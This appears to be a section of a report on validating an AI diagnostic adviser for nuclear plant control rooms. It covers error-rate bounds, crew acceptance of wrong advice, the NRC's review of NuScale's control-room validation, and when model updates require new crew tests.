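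Testing the software separately helps too. It can diagnose thousands of simulated faults without a crew. If it made no mistakes in 299 independent tube leaks, the bound on its error rate for tube leaks would be 1%. If 12 crews had also rejected wrong advice about tube leaks, the combined chance of an error that the crew accepted would be at most

1% × 22% = 0.22%

with at least 90% confidence in both bounds together. This is a much more useful result than either test gives alone. However, the 1% applies to simulated leaks and could be higher in a plant with old sensors. The 22% applies to the wrong diagnoses in the crew test. If the software mostly fails when a bad sensor also misleads the crew, the testers need to use those cases, or they will be multiplying numbers that don't belong together.

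Earlier trials should count as evidence on the same terms. A study with the same screen, the same kind of fault and licensed crews could reasonably add to the evidence from the 12 trials. Tests of an older prototype that never gave wrong advice can help show that the screen is readable, but they provide no evidence about automation bias. The combined evidence can support a decision that the 12 trials alone could not, provided at least some of it comes from crews who received realistic wrong advice.

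### The NuScale validation

NuScale Power's validation is a well-documented example of the NRC accepting a small sample. Up to 12 of NuScale's small reactors would share one control room. None had been built, so the simulator followed the engineering design. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of its safety evaluation, describes seven weeks of tests, and NRC staff watched two of them. The NRC had audited the scenarios and test plan so that NuScale could fix any problems before the crews arrived.

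The 22 participants formed three crews. Nine had held licenses at commercial reactors, eight had been unlicensed operators at commercial plants or operators of Navy reactors, and five were engineers with no operating experience. They had nine weeks of classroom training and ten on the simulator. At least two crews ran each scenario.

Crews used no more than 28% of the time available for the important human actions. Measured workload and situation awareness stayed within acceptable levels. Crews dealt with automation failures. Some operators asked for the display to show all the steps in an automatic sequence instead of only the current one.

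The testers recorded several operator errors, none of which affected safety, but no apparent errors of commission. NRC staff said errors of commission were unlikely to appear in a sample this small. A test of an AI adviser would mainly need to find errors of this kind.

The staff had doubts about using only two crews per scenario. Earlier guidance, the NRC's *Integrated System Validation*, says the number of crews needed depends on how sensitive the plant is to human performance. NuScale answered that its safety analysis relied on no operator action for at least 72 hours after a design-basis accident, and that automatic protection would override most mistaken commands. It also arranged for all three crews to perform each of the six control-room actions in its risk model. The staff accepted this.

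The argument was reasonable for that design, but the example plant couldn't use it, because an older pressurized-water reactor depends much more on its crew. Its licensee would need to test more crews, or provide much better evidence that other defenses would catch a misled crew's errors.

*Audit Summary Report for the Regulatory Audit of NuScale Power, LLC* (Chowdhury, 2019) reports that in one NuScale scenario both crews failed to meet a criterion for declaring the emergency level, which they had 15 minutes to do. This result was clearly bad, since if crews normally failed 20% of the time, both would fail only 4% of the time. The discrepancy initially met the criteria for the highest priority, but NuScale lowered it one level, partly because the failure had not affected plant safety and features of the test had contributed to it.

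NRC staff worried that operators in a more serious event might not carry out the emergency plan. They accepted better training as the remedy after confirming that the displays showed the necessary information. Crews had also made the emergency declaration in other scenarios. Nobody tested the remedy, and the staff agreed that a retest would have had little value because both crews would by then have known to watch for the declaration. A licensee whose crews had followed the adviser's wrong advice would face the same problem, so it should keep some crews in reserve for a retest.

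The auditors also questioned NuScale's use of ratios to judge time margins. Crews had to finish the most safety-critical tasks within 75% of the available time. That leaves 15 minutes to spare when an hour is available, but only one minute when four are. NuScale replied that it had very few short tasks and that none of them was necessary for the plant's safety. Checking an AI adviser's suggestion during a transient would be a short task, so its margin should be set in minutes.

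The NRC can give approval before crews have tested the finished design. In its evaluation of the US460, a later NuScale design, the NRC accepted the control-room design process while the human-factors design was still incomplete.

### When would a model update need new crew tests?

NUREG-0711 has no rule for updating an AI model, but its general criterion for modifications applies, which is whether the change could affect operators' tasks, workload or errors. NuScale's experience suggests that a new test need not repeat the whole validation. After changing a display, NuScale reran one relevant scenario with two operators instead of five and stopped once they had used the new display. Chowdhury reports that NRC staff considered such changes to the test minor.

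It helps to separate how often the advisory software is wrong from how often crews accept its errors. An update always makes the evidence on the software's error rate out of date, but the licensee can replace it by running the updated software on new cases. The evidence on how often crews accept errors may still hold if the screen looks the same and the errors are of the same kind.

| Update | Evidence that could still stand | New evidence needed |
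|---|---|---|
| New computer, identical answers and timing | All of it | Comparison of outputs |
| Retrained model, fewer errors of the same kinds | Crew responses to wrong advice | New error rates and confidence checks |
| Retrained model, new errors that affect important human actions | Crew responses to other faults | Short crew tests with the new errors |
| Advice arrives earlier or later | Readability of the screen | Timed crew runs |
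| Procedure suggestions or written explanations added | Software accuracy, if the diagnosis is unchanged | Validation of all the tasks affected |

A retrained model can be more accurate overall and still make new errors, as in the earlier example of missed feedwater leaks. These errors are most dangerous in situations the old version handled well, because crews may have stopped double-checking its output. The NRC already asks applicants to test whether habits from an old interface interfere with using a new one, and the same idea would apply to habits formed with an earlier version of a model.

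If a language model words its explanations differently each time, testers would need to show crews a range of wordings, including the model's most persuasive explanations for a wrong diagnosis.

Small updates can also add up. If each version differs from the one before in only 0.5% of cases, no single update may seem to need a crew test, but the fifth version could differ from the first in up to 2% of cases. The licensee should therefore compare each new version with the last one that crews tested, and set a limit on how much the two can differ before crews must test the new one.
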